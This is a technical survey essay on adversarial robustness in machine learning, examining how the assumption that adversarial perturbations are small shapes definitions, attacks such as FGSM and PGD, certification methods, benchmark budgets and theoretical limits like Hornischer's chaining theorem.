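# The assumption of minimal manipulations in adversarial robustness, and whether real changes to inputs respect it

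## Adversarial examples and what "minimal" can mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone designed to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known cases, a researcher takes a photograph that a model labels correctly and alters its pixels so slightly that nobody notices, and the model then gives a wrong label, often with high confidence. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving right answers when someone tampers with its inputs like this. Most research on it rests on what can be called the minimal-change premise, the assumption that an adversarial example differs only slightly from an original that the model handles correctly. The definition doesn't require the change to be small. A spammer who rewrites half a message to get it past a filter has also made an adversarial example.

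Most experiments use image classifiers, which take a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the popular CIFAR-10 test set, has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. Researchers usually scale these to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). An ordinary 8-bit image file has 256 levels, so the smallest step it can record on this scale is 1/255. The classifier is a function f that takes such a list x, computes a score for each possible label ("cat", "truck") and returns the label with the highest score. The true label y is the correct answer, which for a photograph is usually whatever people would say it shows, since there is rarely any other standard. If x′ is an altered version of x, the perturbation is the difference x′ − x, taken number by number.

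Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals (any wrong label, or one particular wrong label), knowledge (everything about the model, or only the answers it returns) and permitted actions. The minimal-change premise is a claim about the permitted actions. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in their survey *Adversarial Examples*, complain that most papers on attacks neglect the threat model. This is probably part of why "small" came to have several meanings.

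### Spam filters and the attacker's costs

Research on hostile inputs started with spam, where cost limited the attacker. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Each change to a message has a cost, the costs add up to a total W(x, x′), and a message that gets through earns the spammer a fixed gain. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost altered message that the filter passes, which the paper calls the minimum cost camouflage, and sends it only if its cost is below the gain. The limit is commercial, because a spammer will not alter a message so much that it stops selling the product.

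They set the gain at 20 and deducted 1 for each added word, so the simulated spammer could add about 20 words. The test collection held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. A standard filter, which adds up evidence word by word, missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer added words, and 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, which roughly keeps the meaning. A filter designed to account for the spammer's best move missed 93 when words were added and 164 when synonyms were swapped in.

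Dalvi and colleagues had assumed a spammer who knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and let the attacker send test messages and watch which ones the filter blocked. Their cost function starts from the ideal sales message xᵃ and charges for every departure from it:

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

The weights aᵢ allow some words to matter more than others, and removing the product's name should have a higher weight than removing most other words. In the experiments every word had the same weight, and disguising a message took a median of 10 to 34 word changes, depending on the filter and on the list of words the attacker tried. Finding the disguise took a median of 9,000 to 261,000 test messages, which the cost function does not count.

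With equal weights and features that only record whether a word is present, a(x) is the number of changed words. Later work used the same formula to count changed pixels. But Lowd and Meek used it to measure lost sales, and they put no limit on how odd a message could look as long as it still produced sales. Serban and colleagues point out that early attacks of this kind could change every character of an e-mail, whereas attacks in the later literature could change perhaps a few.

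### Measuring a change to a picture

Pixels have no price list, so researchers on images put a distance in the place of the cost. The usual distances are ℓp norms. For a perturbation with entries δ₁ to δₙ the general formula is

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

and three versions dominate. ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line length. ℓ∞, the limit for very large p, is the largest single change. ℓ0 counts the entries that changed at all (strictly it is a count and no norm, but the name has stuck).

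A three-pixel grey image shows how the norms differ. If its pixel values change from (0.20, 0.50, 0.80) to (0.20, 0.53, 0.76), the perturbation is (0, 0.03, −0.04). Its ℓ0 size is 2, its ℓ2 size is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, and its ℓ∞ size is 0.04. Changing only the first pixel of the original, from 0.20 to 0.50, instead gives an ℓ0 size of 1 and ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes of 0.30. Which change is smaller depends on the norm, so "the smallest change" has no meaning until a norm is specified.

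A robustness test also needs a limit on the size of the change, called the budget and written ε. All inputs within ε of an original input form a ball around it. For ℓ∞, the ball is a box in which each input value can change by at most ε in either direction, independently of the others.

### How small changes came to define the field

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the name "adversarial examples" and the picture most people now have of them. They expected a good classifier to withstand small perturbations, on the ground that a small perturbation cannot change what kind of object an image shows. Later in the same paper the claim is milder: imperceptibly tiny perturbations do not *normally* change the class. To test the expectation they picked a wrong label l and solved, approximately, this problem:

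minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The problem is to find the picture closest to x that the classifier labels l, with all m pixel values in the legal range. Solving this exactly is infeasible for neural networks, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the classifier's loss for label l (a number that falls as the classifier's probability for l rises), and searched over the weight.

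The attack worked on every network and every sample tested. For AlexNet, then among the best image classifiers, 64 randomly chosen pictures needed an average distortion (root-mean-square change per pixel) of about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. The altered pictures shown in the paper were all classified as "ostrich". On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, two small neural networks fell to 0% accuracy on their training digits at average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065. Random noise of size 0.1, larger than either distortion, caused no errors in those two networks. With noise of size 1, the digits were hardly readable, but classification was still right 51% of the time.

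The failures therefore depend far more on the direction of the change than on its size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a linear model. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x. A perturbation η then shifts the score by w·η. If no entry of η may exceed ε in absolute value, the perturbation that raises the score most sets each entry to +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. With n weights of average absolute value m, the score rises by εmn.

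Suppose an image consists of 3,072 numbers, the weights all have size 0.01 with mixed signs, and every number changes by 8/255 ≈ 0.031. Each change then moves the score by about 0.00031. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the contributions add up to 3,072 × 0.00031 ≈ 0.96. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.00031 ≈ 0.017. The two perturbations have the same size under all three norms, but the first has about 55 times the effect of the second.

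The aligned shift of 0.96 is about three times the typical size of the picture's own score, 0.32, if the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the weights' signs are unrelated to the picture. Trained weights are related to the picture, so real scores will be larger, and this example only gives a sense of scale. The gap between the aligned and random shifts also widens with resolution. If the change per pixel and the size of the weights stay fixed, the aligned shift grows with n, while the random shift grows only with the square root of n.

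Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss of a network with parameters θ on picture x with label y. Its gradient with respect to x gives, for every pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method moves every value by ε in that direction, all in one step:

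η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Their demonstration on the network GoogLeNet became the standard illustration of the field. A picture of a panda perturbed with ε = 0.007 still looks like a panda, but the network labels it a gibbon. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note that this perturbation is too small for a standard 8-bit image file to store.

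Other experiments in the same paper, however, use a much larger ε. For MNIST it is 0.25, a quarter of the full range from black to white. At that size, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the adversarial digits wrong and a stronger network got 89.4% wrong. A network of the stronger kind trained on digits with random ±ε noise still got 86.2% of the adversarial digits wrong, as one would expect from the coin-toss arithmetic. Training on gradient-sign examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

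The linear account has held up reasonably well as theory. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a version of it for convolutional networks, the type long standard for images. For networks with random weights and two possible labels, under mild conditions on the input, one gradient step flips the answer with probability at least 0.95. The step's ℓ2 length is of the order of ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values. For an image with 3,072 values, this is about 1.8% of the image's ℓ2 length, up to a constant factor that the theorem does not specify. This order is essentially optimal, because even a random linear classifier needs a change that large. The proof covers untrained networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions. It suggests that adversarial examples arise from high-dimensional geometry, but it does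 not establish how close a trained network's errors are to its inputs.

### Five claims in one word

"Minimal" in this literature can stand for at least five claims. Let x be the original input, y its true label, and x′ the altered input, and fix a norm.

1. Nearest error: f(x′) ≠ y, and no input closer to x has this property.
2. Error within a budget: f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Any such input will do, however far it lies from the nearest one.
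3. Unseen change: people who compare x and x′ under stated viewing conditions can do no better than guess which is which.
4. Same true label: the correct answer for x′ is still y.
5. Cheap change: the cost W(x, x′) to the attacker is less than the gain from the error.

The first two are facts about a model and a norm, so a computer can test for them, at least approximately. People have to judge whether a change is unseen and, in most tasks, check the true label. The cost depends on the attacker's business. The first two also compare the model's answer with y, the label of the original input, without checking whether y still fits x′.

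For the panda, the first four claims plausibly all hold, or nearly so, which is why one word could describe them all. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the nearest error, found that people could hardly see the change, and assumed that the true label was unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues first argued that a classifier should not respond to a difference that a sensor cannot record. That argument applies when ε is below 1/255. For the digits with ε = 0.25, they argue instead that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. So "small" first meant that nobody can see the change, and then that everybody still sees the same digit.

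The claims separate easily outside the panda's neighbourhood. Every pair comes apart:

| Holds | Fails | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest error | Error within a budget | A network's nearest error lies at ℓ∞ distance 12/255, and the test permits 8/255. |
| Nearest error | Unseen change | Under ℓ0 the nearest error turns one black pixel white, in plain view. |
| Nearest error | Same true label | The task is to say whether average brightness exceeds 0.5, and the classifier is perfect. The nearest picture that counts as an error is one whose true label has changed. |
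| Nearest error | Cheap change | Deleting the product's name gets a spam message through with one changed word, and the message no longer sells anything. |
| Error within a budget | Unseen change | Goodfellow and colleagues shift the pixels of a digit by 0.25. |
| Error within a budget | Same true label | The task is to recognise prime numbers and the budget is 1. Going from 7 to 8 stays within it. |
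| Error within a budget | Cheap change | An attacker must upload an 8-bit file, which cannot hold the panda perturbation at any price. |
| Same true label | Unseen change | Elsayed and colleagues use perturbations of 32 on a scale of 255. Viewers can notice them, and with unlimited time still see the same kind of object. |
| Cheap change | Unseen change | A spammer appends 20 innocent words. |
| Same true label | Cheap change | A spammer appends 1,000 innocent words. The message is still spam, but at the prices of Dalvi and colleagues it costs fifty times what it earns. |

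Some of these claims are logically linked. If the true label is defined as what people say it is, then a change people cannot see will not alter it, though a visible change may not alter it either. An error exists within a budget exactly when the nearest error lies within that budget, which is useful for measurement. The cost of a change is not logically linked to any of the other claims, because it depends on what the attacker sells, steals or hides.

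The change that takes an attacker the least effort can be larger than the smallest change that causes an error. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits as little as possible to fool one of two small networks, then tested them on the other. The other network misclassified between 6.6% and 20.3% of them, depending on which network the digits had been altered to fool. An attacker who cannot inspect the target therefore gains little from finding the nearest error of some other model, and may do better with a larger, cruder change.

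### Whether smallness belongs in the definition

Of the two definitions of an adversarial example in use, one requires the change to the input to be small. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) describe inputs formed by small but intentionally worst-case perturbations, and the formal definition that Serban and colleagues take from Szegedy and colleagues requires the perturbation to be minimal. Read strictly, the formal definition would exclude the panda image from Goodfellow and colleagues, because the fast gradient sign method takes a step of fixed size and never checks whether a shorter one would have worked. Serban and colleagues acknowledge that the minimality condition does not always hold in practice.

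The other definition is based on the attacker's intent. Elsayed and colleagues quote it from later work by Goodfellow and others: adversarial examples are inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". They add that, contrary to two common readings, this definition doesn't require adversarial examples to be imperceptible or the model's answer to differ from human judgement. This mattered because they wanted to know whether adversarial examples can mislead people, and either requirement would have settled that question by definition, before any experiment.

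The attacker-based definition is better for security, since it covers both the padded spam message and the panda. Serban and colleagues go further and say that the demand for minimal perturbations is over-emphasised from a security point of view. They argue that a model does not distinguish large perturbations from small ones and that in most deployments no person is watching the inputs, so any requirement that the attacker be subtle must be justified by the actual situation. They do see a use for small changes in studying robustness to sensor wear and slight shifts in data, where there is no attacker. Their argument seems right where nobody inspects the inputs, but where somebody does, the threat model should include the risk of being noticed among the attacker's constraints.

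But even with smallness dropped from the definition, Elsayed and colleagues still rely on it to decide what counts as a mistake. A mistake requires a right answer, and they acknowledge that the right answer is hard to determine for a picture that no longer corresponds to any real scene. Number problems such as primality have an objective answer. For their images, they count a label as wrong if it differs from the one people gave the unaltered picture, and they assume that their perturbations are too small to change the true class.

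### One budget or a curve over many

The difference between the nearest error and any error within a budget also divides the ways of measuring robustness. A fixed-budget test chooses ε in advance and reports robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still gets right under the worst change anyone can find in the ball. A nearest-error test asks, for each input, how far away the closest error is. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the connection as a formula. If δ*(x) is the smallest perturbation that makes the model err on x, then robust accuracy at budget ε is

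ρ(ε) = share of test inputs with ‖δ*(x)‖ > ε

One run of nearest-error searches therefore gives robust accuracy at every budget, which can be plotted as a robustness curve, while a fixed-budget test gives only one point on that curve.

A single point on the curve doesn't show how close the errors are. Suppose two models each misclassify 40 of 100 pictures at a budget of 8/255, but the errors lie at about 7/255 in one model and 1/255 in the other. Both have a robust accuracy of 60%. Serban and colleagues describe two measures from earlier work that together would distinguish these models, and both can be computed from the curve. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs with an error inside the budget. Adversarial severity is the average distance to the nearest error among those inputs, where a shorter distance is worse.

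Measuring robustness at a single budget can also make the ranking of two classifiers depend on which budget is chosen. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, begin with a toy data set that two classifiers separate perfectly, one with a smooth boundary and the other with a squiggly one. At budget ε, attacks succeed on half the points for the smooth classifier and on none for the squiggly one. At 2ε, they still succeed on half the points for the smooth classifier but on all of them for the squiggly one. The paper proves that for any two non-overlapping sets of budgets, there are data and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

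Real models do the same. Risse and colleagues tested five published CIFAR-10 classifiers under ℓ∞. Converted from their error rates into robust accuracy, the results for the four that researchers had trained for robustness, with a normally trained network for comparison, are:

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (on the worst perturbations found within a budget) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
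| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first of the four at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. A paper of the time could have reported any of these budgets without surprising readers. Of 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget. Risse and colleagues knew of no reasons anyone had given for the customary values.

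They also saw signs that training had been tailored to the benchmark. For two data sets, the curve of a robustly trained model bends at roughly the perturbation budget it was trained for. If training pushes the nearest errors only just past the official limit, the reported score improves but the model becomes little more robust.

These networks are small by present standards, but the problem persists. Scionis and colleagues re-examined defences from RobustBench, the main public ranking, which scores each model at one reference budget. When they changed the budget, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞. They propose a score that adds up, over the whole range of budgets, how far each model falls short of the best model at each budget. This is less arbitrary than using one threshold, but it is still a single number,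 so two models whose curves cross can have the same score.

Attack programs find an error, but seldom one that is provably the nearest, so every measured distance is an upper bound and the measured robustness curve overstates the model's robustness. Each curve also applies to only one norm, and it doesn't show the perturbation size beyond which it stops being meaningful. Risse and colleagues say that some notion of scale is still necessary and that it has to come from the data. The brightness task from the table shows why. The perfect classifier for "is the average above 0.5?" labels every picture correctly. Yet under ℓ∞, once the budget passes 0.5, every picture has another in its ball with the opposite true label, so the perfect classifier's robustness curve is zero.

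## Why definitions of robustness depend on small changes

The perfect brightness classifier scores zero because a robustness test does not look up the true label of an altered picture. It reuses the label of the original. There is a short argument for doing so:

1. A person has given the original x its true label y.
2. No change within the budget ε alters the true label.
3. So every input in the ball around x also has the true label y.
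4. So any other answer, anywhere in the ball, is an error.

Each altered picture gets the original's true label, which can be called an inherited label, without asking anyone to label the altered picture. This relies on the assumption that small changes keep the true label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, counts x′ as an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a distance and ε is small. It justifies this definition by explicitly assuming that small changes under D "do not change the true class of the input".

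In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use the term "label propagation" for giving a point the label of a nearby point that already has one. They trace it to the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, who, they say, wanted a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, so this account is probably right.

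When nearby pictures inherit a label, one person's answer labels a huge number of them. In an 8-bit file, a budget of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture take up to 17 levels. The ball around one picture therefore holds up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, different pictures. Without inherited labels, a computer could score a model only on pictures that somebody had looked at. Even with them, the balls around all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures cover less than one part in 10³⁶⁰⁰ of the possible pictures. Gilmer and colleagues remark that evaluating a model automatically on pictures outside the balls is difficult.

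If some small changes alter the true label, a computer can still find an x′ that the model labels differently from x, but it can no longer tell whether the model made a mistake or was right both times. This affects attacks least, because one altered picture and one person to look at it are enough to show that a ball contains an error. Checking 10,000 pictures by hand is tedious but feasible. To show that a ball contains no error, somebody would have to confirm the label of every picture in it. Training on altered pictures falls in between. Altering 50,000 pictures afresh in each of 100 passes produces 5 million pictures whose labels nobody has checked.

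### Where the true label enters the formulas

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, define a model F as ε-locally robust at x if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

This definition of local robustness doesn't refer to the true label, so a model that labels every picture "cat" satisfies it everywhere. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) notes that, by a related measure of stability, the most stable model is a constant function, which is useless for prediction. Local robustness requires predictions to stay the same, which is only desirable where the correct label stays the same too.

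Carlini and colleagues give two measures that do contain the true label. One is the worst-case expected loss,

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ]

where E is the average over originals and their labels, and L is the loss. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the share of test inputs with an error in the ball, or 1 minus the robust accuracy. The other is the mean smallest perturbation,

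E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ min D(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ y ]

An example with a single number as input shows how the three definitions differ. Suppose a sorting machine measures a tomato's redness on a scale from 0 to 1 and labels the tomato ripe if its redness is 0.5 or higher. The budget is 0.1, and the test set has four tomatoes.

| Redness | True label | Machine's label | Locally robust | Right throughout the ball | Distance to nearest error |
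|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | unripe | unripe | yes | yes | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | unripe | unripe | no | no | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | unripe | ripe | yes | no | 0 |
| 0.90 | ripe | ripe | yes | yes | 0.40 |

The machine is locally robust on three of the four tomatoes, its robust accuracy is 50%, and its mean smallest perturbation is about 0.16. It counts as non-robust on the tomato at 0.45 only because the formulas keep the label "unripe" for a reading of, say, 0.52. None of the formulas can determine whether a tomato that red would still be unripe.

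Papers also define adversarial examples differently. Carlini and colleagues note that some authors count x′ as adversarial whenever the model labels it differently from x, whether or not the model was right about x.

The worst-case loss takes a maximum because random testing misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching it. A fixed ball also makes a claim of robustness refutable, because a single misclassified picture in the ball disproves the claim for that input. A claim to withstand "attacks" in general is either impossible to test or trivially false. This precision probably helped the format to spread. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers with much the same rules, under which the attacker gets a random test input and may change it by up to ε in some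 ℓp norm.

### Attacks and training inside the ball

Computing the worst case exactly is usually intractable, so researchers search for it. Their standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues established in 2017. It repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The search starts from a random point in the ball and takes steps of size α. After each step, the projection Π moves any value outside the ball or the legal range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel that starts at 0.500 and always moves up reaches 0.531 after four steps and stays there. After a fixed number of steps, the search restarts from another random point, and the attacker keeps the worst picture found.

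The attacker can search only within the ball around the original input. Each perturbed input inherits the original's label, y, which the attacker needs to compute the loss it is trying to raise and to judge whether the attack succeeded.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training of the network. The goal is to find parameters θ that

minimise E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max J(θ, x + η, y) over all η with ‖η‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

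For each batch of training pictures, the program runs the attack against the current network, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered pictures, which keep their original labels. With ten attack steps, each update takes about eleven gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. Khan and colleagues rate adversarial training as the most effective empirical defence, but it reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs and gives no formal guarantee. If the original label is wrong somewhere in the ball, the network also learns the wrong answer there.

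Failing to find an adversarial example proves little, because a better search might have found one. Khan and colleagues describe how two researchers re-tested 49 published defences with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case. It was more than 10 percentage points lower in 13 cases and more than 30 points lower in eight.

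### Proofs that cover the whole ball

A certificate replaces the search for adversarial examples with a proof. Mangal and colleagues call a certifier sound if it certifies an input only when the model is locally robust there. A complete certifier also produces an adversarial example whenever it rejects an input. Complete certification is NP-complete for deep networks, so in practice it does not scale to large ones. Most certifiers are therefore incomplete, and an input they reject may or may not have an adversarial example nearby.

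Some certificates depend on a limit on how much a network can stretch distances. Suppose the outputs of a network's early layers are never more than L times as far apart as the inputs, and the final classifier's answer stays the same within a distance ε of such an output. Khan and colleagues prove that the whole model's answer then stays the same within ε/L of the input. If L is 4 and ε is 2, that distance is 0.5. The guarantee does not fully apply to their own networks, because training only encourages the limit at randomly sampled points, so they describe the resulting robustness as empirical.

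Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form in 2019, works for large networks because it uses only their outputs. To classify an image x using any classifier f, the method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and records the class that f predicts. It repeats this many times and returns the most frequent class. This procedure is a new classifier, and the certificate applies to it, not to f.

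Let p be the probability that f answers "cat" for a noisy copy of x, and suppose p is above one half. Someone now shifts x by a perturbation δ. The probability of "cat" can fall, but only so far, because the clouds of noisy copies around x and x + δ overlap. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, it falls furthest when f's "cat" region ends at a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. In that worst case the new probability is

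Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as this value exceeds one half, which holds whenever

‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

If σ = 0.5 and p is at least 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16. A shift of length 1 can lower the probability of "cat" from 99% to no less than 63%.

The program estimates p from samples. If 688 noisy copies in a row come out as "cat", p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and it is slow to compute. Mangal and colleagues report that researchers typically run such methods on only 1% of the validation pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

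If an attacker spreads a change with an ℓ2 size of 1.16 evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, each value moves by 0.021, a little over five of the 255 brightness steps. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common format for ImageNet, each value moves by less than one step. Within the same radius, the attacker could instead change a single colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1.

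The proof establishes that the model answers "cat" for every picture within 1.16 of x, but not that every such picture is of a cat. If one of them shows a dog, the certificate guarantees that the model misclassifies it.

### The usual budgets

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted budgets that were already customary. Its public ranking permits changes of up to 8/255 under ℓ∞ or 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and up to 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The paper explains that researchers choose these thresholds so that the true label should stay the same for every ordinary input. This is a reason for an upper limit, but it does not explain why the limit is 8/255 rather than 6/255, and it is compatible with the complaint of Risse and colleagues that nobody had justified the customary values.

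RobustBench scores each model with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each on the images for which the earlier attacks failed. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, one searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, and one uses only the model's outputs. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas certificates give a lower bound that is often far too low. The ranking excludes randomized classifiers, including those that rely on random noise at test time, as smoothing does, because their outputs vary from run to run and standard attacks work poorly on them.

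In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255, a limit of eight brightness steps, had an accuracy of 92.23% on unaltered pictures and a robust accuracy of 66.56%. A 2023 entry reached 93.27% and 71.07%. The 2023 network gets about 93 of 100 unaltered pictures right, but an attack within this limit can make it misclassify about 22 of those.

### The assumption in papers of 2026

Small perturbation budgets remain the default, and not only for photographs. Khan and colleagues define adversarial perturbations as imperceptible changes that flip a prediction, and search for them in a norm ball. They write that straight-line distance between images is not meaningful, so they compare images by a network's internal features, but they still measure robustness with budgets on the pixels. Their best model keeps about 52.9% accuracy on handwritten digits under PGD at ε = 0.20, where the accuracy of the unconstrained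 models essentially collapses.

In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that looks for faint inserts in CT scans of a plastic test body. The network had learned to reproduce human observers' ratings of each scan, from 0 (no object present) to 3 (object certainly present). One-step attacks caused misclassification rates of up to 75%, and adversarial training cut the success of a stronger attack on the ratings from close to 50% to 7%. The paper defines an adversarial example by the smallest perturbation that changes the network's output. It also assumes that the perturbation leaves the human rating unchanged, written as h(x) = h(x_adv), where h(x) is what a human observer reports for scan x. This assumption is demanding here because the observers were judging objects near the limit of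 what they could see.

*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (Tai, 2026) studies robotics models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into a movement. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε. Tai cites experiments in which a limit of 16/255, which he describes as imperceptible, cut the task success rate of the model OpenVLA-7B from 95% to under 5%. The correct movement is taken from an expert's demonstration on the unaltered image, so the altered image inherits an action instead of a label. Three papers are a small sample, but image classification, medical imaging and robotics are different enough to suggest that defining robustness by small changes is common across the whole field.

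### What happens when the small steps repeat

The inherited-label argument takes only one step away from a labelled original. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that repeating the argument, by treating each altered picture as a new original with its own ball, has disastrous consequences.

The theorem concerns a set X of allowed inputs, such as all realistic images. It assumes that X is path-connected, which means that any allowed input can change continuously into any other while passing only through allowed inputs. If the model's answer at every allowed input stays the same for all allowed inputs closer than a fixed radius ε, as measured by a fixed distance d, then the model gives the same answer everywhere in X.

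To prove this, suppose the model answers "2" for an input s and something else for s′. A path of allowed inputs connects s to s′, and we can pick points s₀ = s, s₁, s₂, …, s_N = s′ along it so that each is less than ε from the next. The model must give the same answer for every allowed input within ε of s₀, so it answers "2" for s₁. Since s₁ is also an allowed input, the same requirement applies there, and the model answers "2" for s₂. After N steps, we find that the model answers "2" for s′, which contradicts the assumption.

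The chain can be short. Corresponding values in two 8-bit pictures of the same size differ by at most 255 levels, so 32 steps that change each value by at most 8 levels can turn one picture into the other. Digital files don't vary continuously, but Hornischer notes that the theorem requires only a chain of sufficiently similar inputs. If every 8-bit picture is an allowed input, no classifier that gives different answers for different pictures can be stable at 8/255 on all of them.

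Hornischer compares this to the philosopher Timothy Williamson's argument about a person who feels cold at dawn and hot at noon. If feeling cold always put the person in a position to know it, and anything known also had to be true in very similar states, then feeling cold at one millisecond would imply feeling cold at the next, and so on until noon.

Robust accuracy is compatible with the theorem because it requires stable answers only around the test pictures. A picture at the edge of a test picture's ball must get the test picture's label, but its own neighbours outside the ball need not, so the label doesn't have to spread any further. The theorem is a problem for the usual hope behind the score, which is that a deployed model will be just as stable on every input it receives.

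#### Gaps between classes

One reply is that realistic inputs are not connected. If every allowed picture of a cat is at least ε away from every allowed picture of a truck, no chain leads from one group to the other, and a model can be perfectly stable within each group and still distinguish the two groups. Hornischer accepts that the result is harmless in such cases. Mangal and colleagues rely on such gaps to argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification need not conflict in theory, under separation assumptions they consider mild and realistic.

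Giving each changed picture its original's label is consistent only if originals with different true labels are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, their balls of radius ε overlap, and a picture halfway between them inherits both labels, so no model can be right throughout both balls.

Hornischer objects that many tasks have no clean gap between classes. Cats and trucks do seem to be separated by one at the usual perturbation budgets, but ripe and unripe tomatoes are not, because redness varies smoothly between them. A gap also looks doubtful for the CT scans, where the classes are degrees of an observer's confidence.

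A model can also create its own gap between classes. Mangal and colleagues describe systems that try to certify each input as it arrives and give no answer if the check fails. Such a system gives no answer in a strip between the inputs it certifies as "2" and those it certifies as "3". The chain of small changes then ends in that strip, but some inputs are left without an answer.

#### Radii that vary with the input

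The theorem fails if the radius may shrink near the boundary between two answers. Under this condition, which Hornischer calls non-uniform robustness, every input must have some ε greater than zero within which the answer stays the same, but ε can differ between inputs. The steps of the chain then get smaller and smaller toward the boundary, so the chain never has to cross it.

Hornischer himself objects that this demand is far too weak. A stop-sign detector might compute a score between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" if the score exceeds 0.9. Typical networks are continuous functions, so if a picture scores above 0.9, every picture in some tiny ball around it does too. Every such detector is therefore robust in its "yes" answers, however bad its training. Requiring a minimum radius, for instance one that computer arithmetic can represent, brings back the fixed radius, and the theorem applies again.

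The objection is weaker if one measures the radius instead of only asking whether it is above zero. Randomized smoothing does this with a certified radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(p), which varies by input and falls to zero as p approaches one half. Hornischer mentions the average of the largest safe radius over all inputs as a possible measure. This is close to the mean smallest perturbation of Carlini and colleagues, except that their measure uses the true label and gives a misclassified original a distance of zero.

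#### Robustness as a probability

Hornischer also considers a definition that tolerates some failures. Each input s has a probability distribution over inputs, with more weight on those similar to s. The answer at s counts as robust if the inputs with the same answer as s have a total weight above a threshold τ, such as 0.7.

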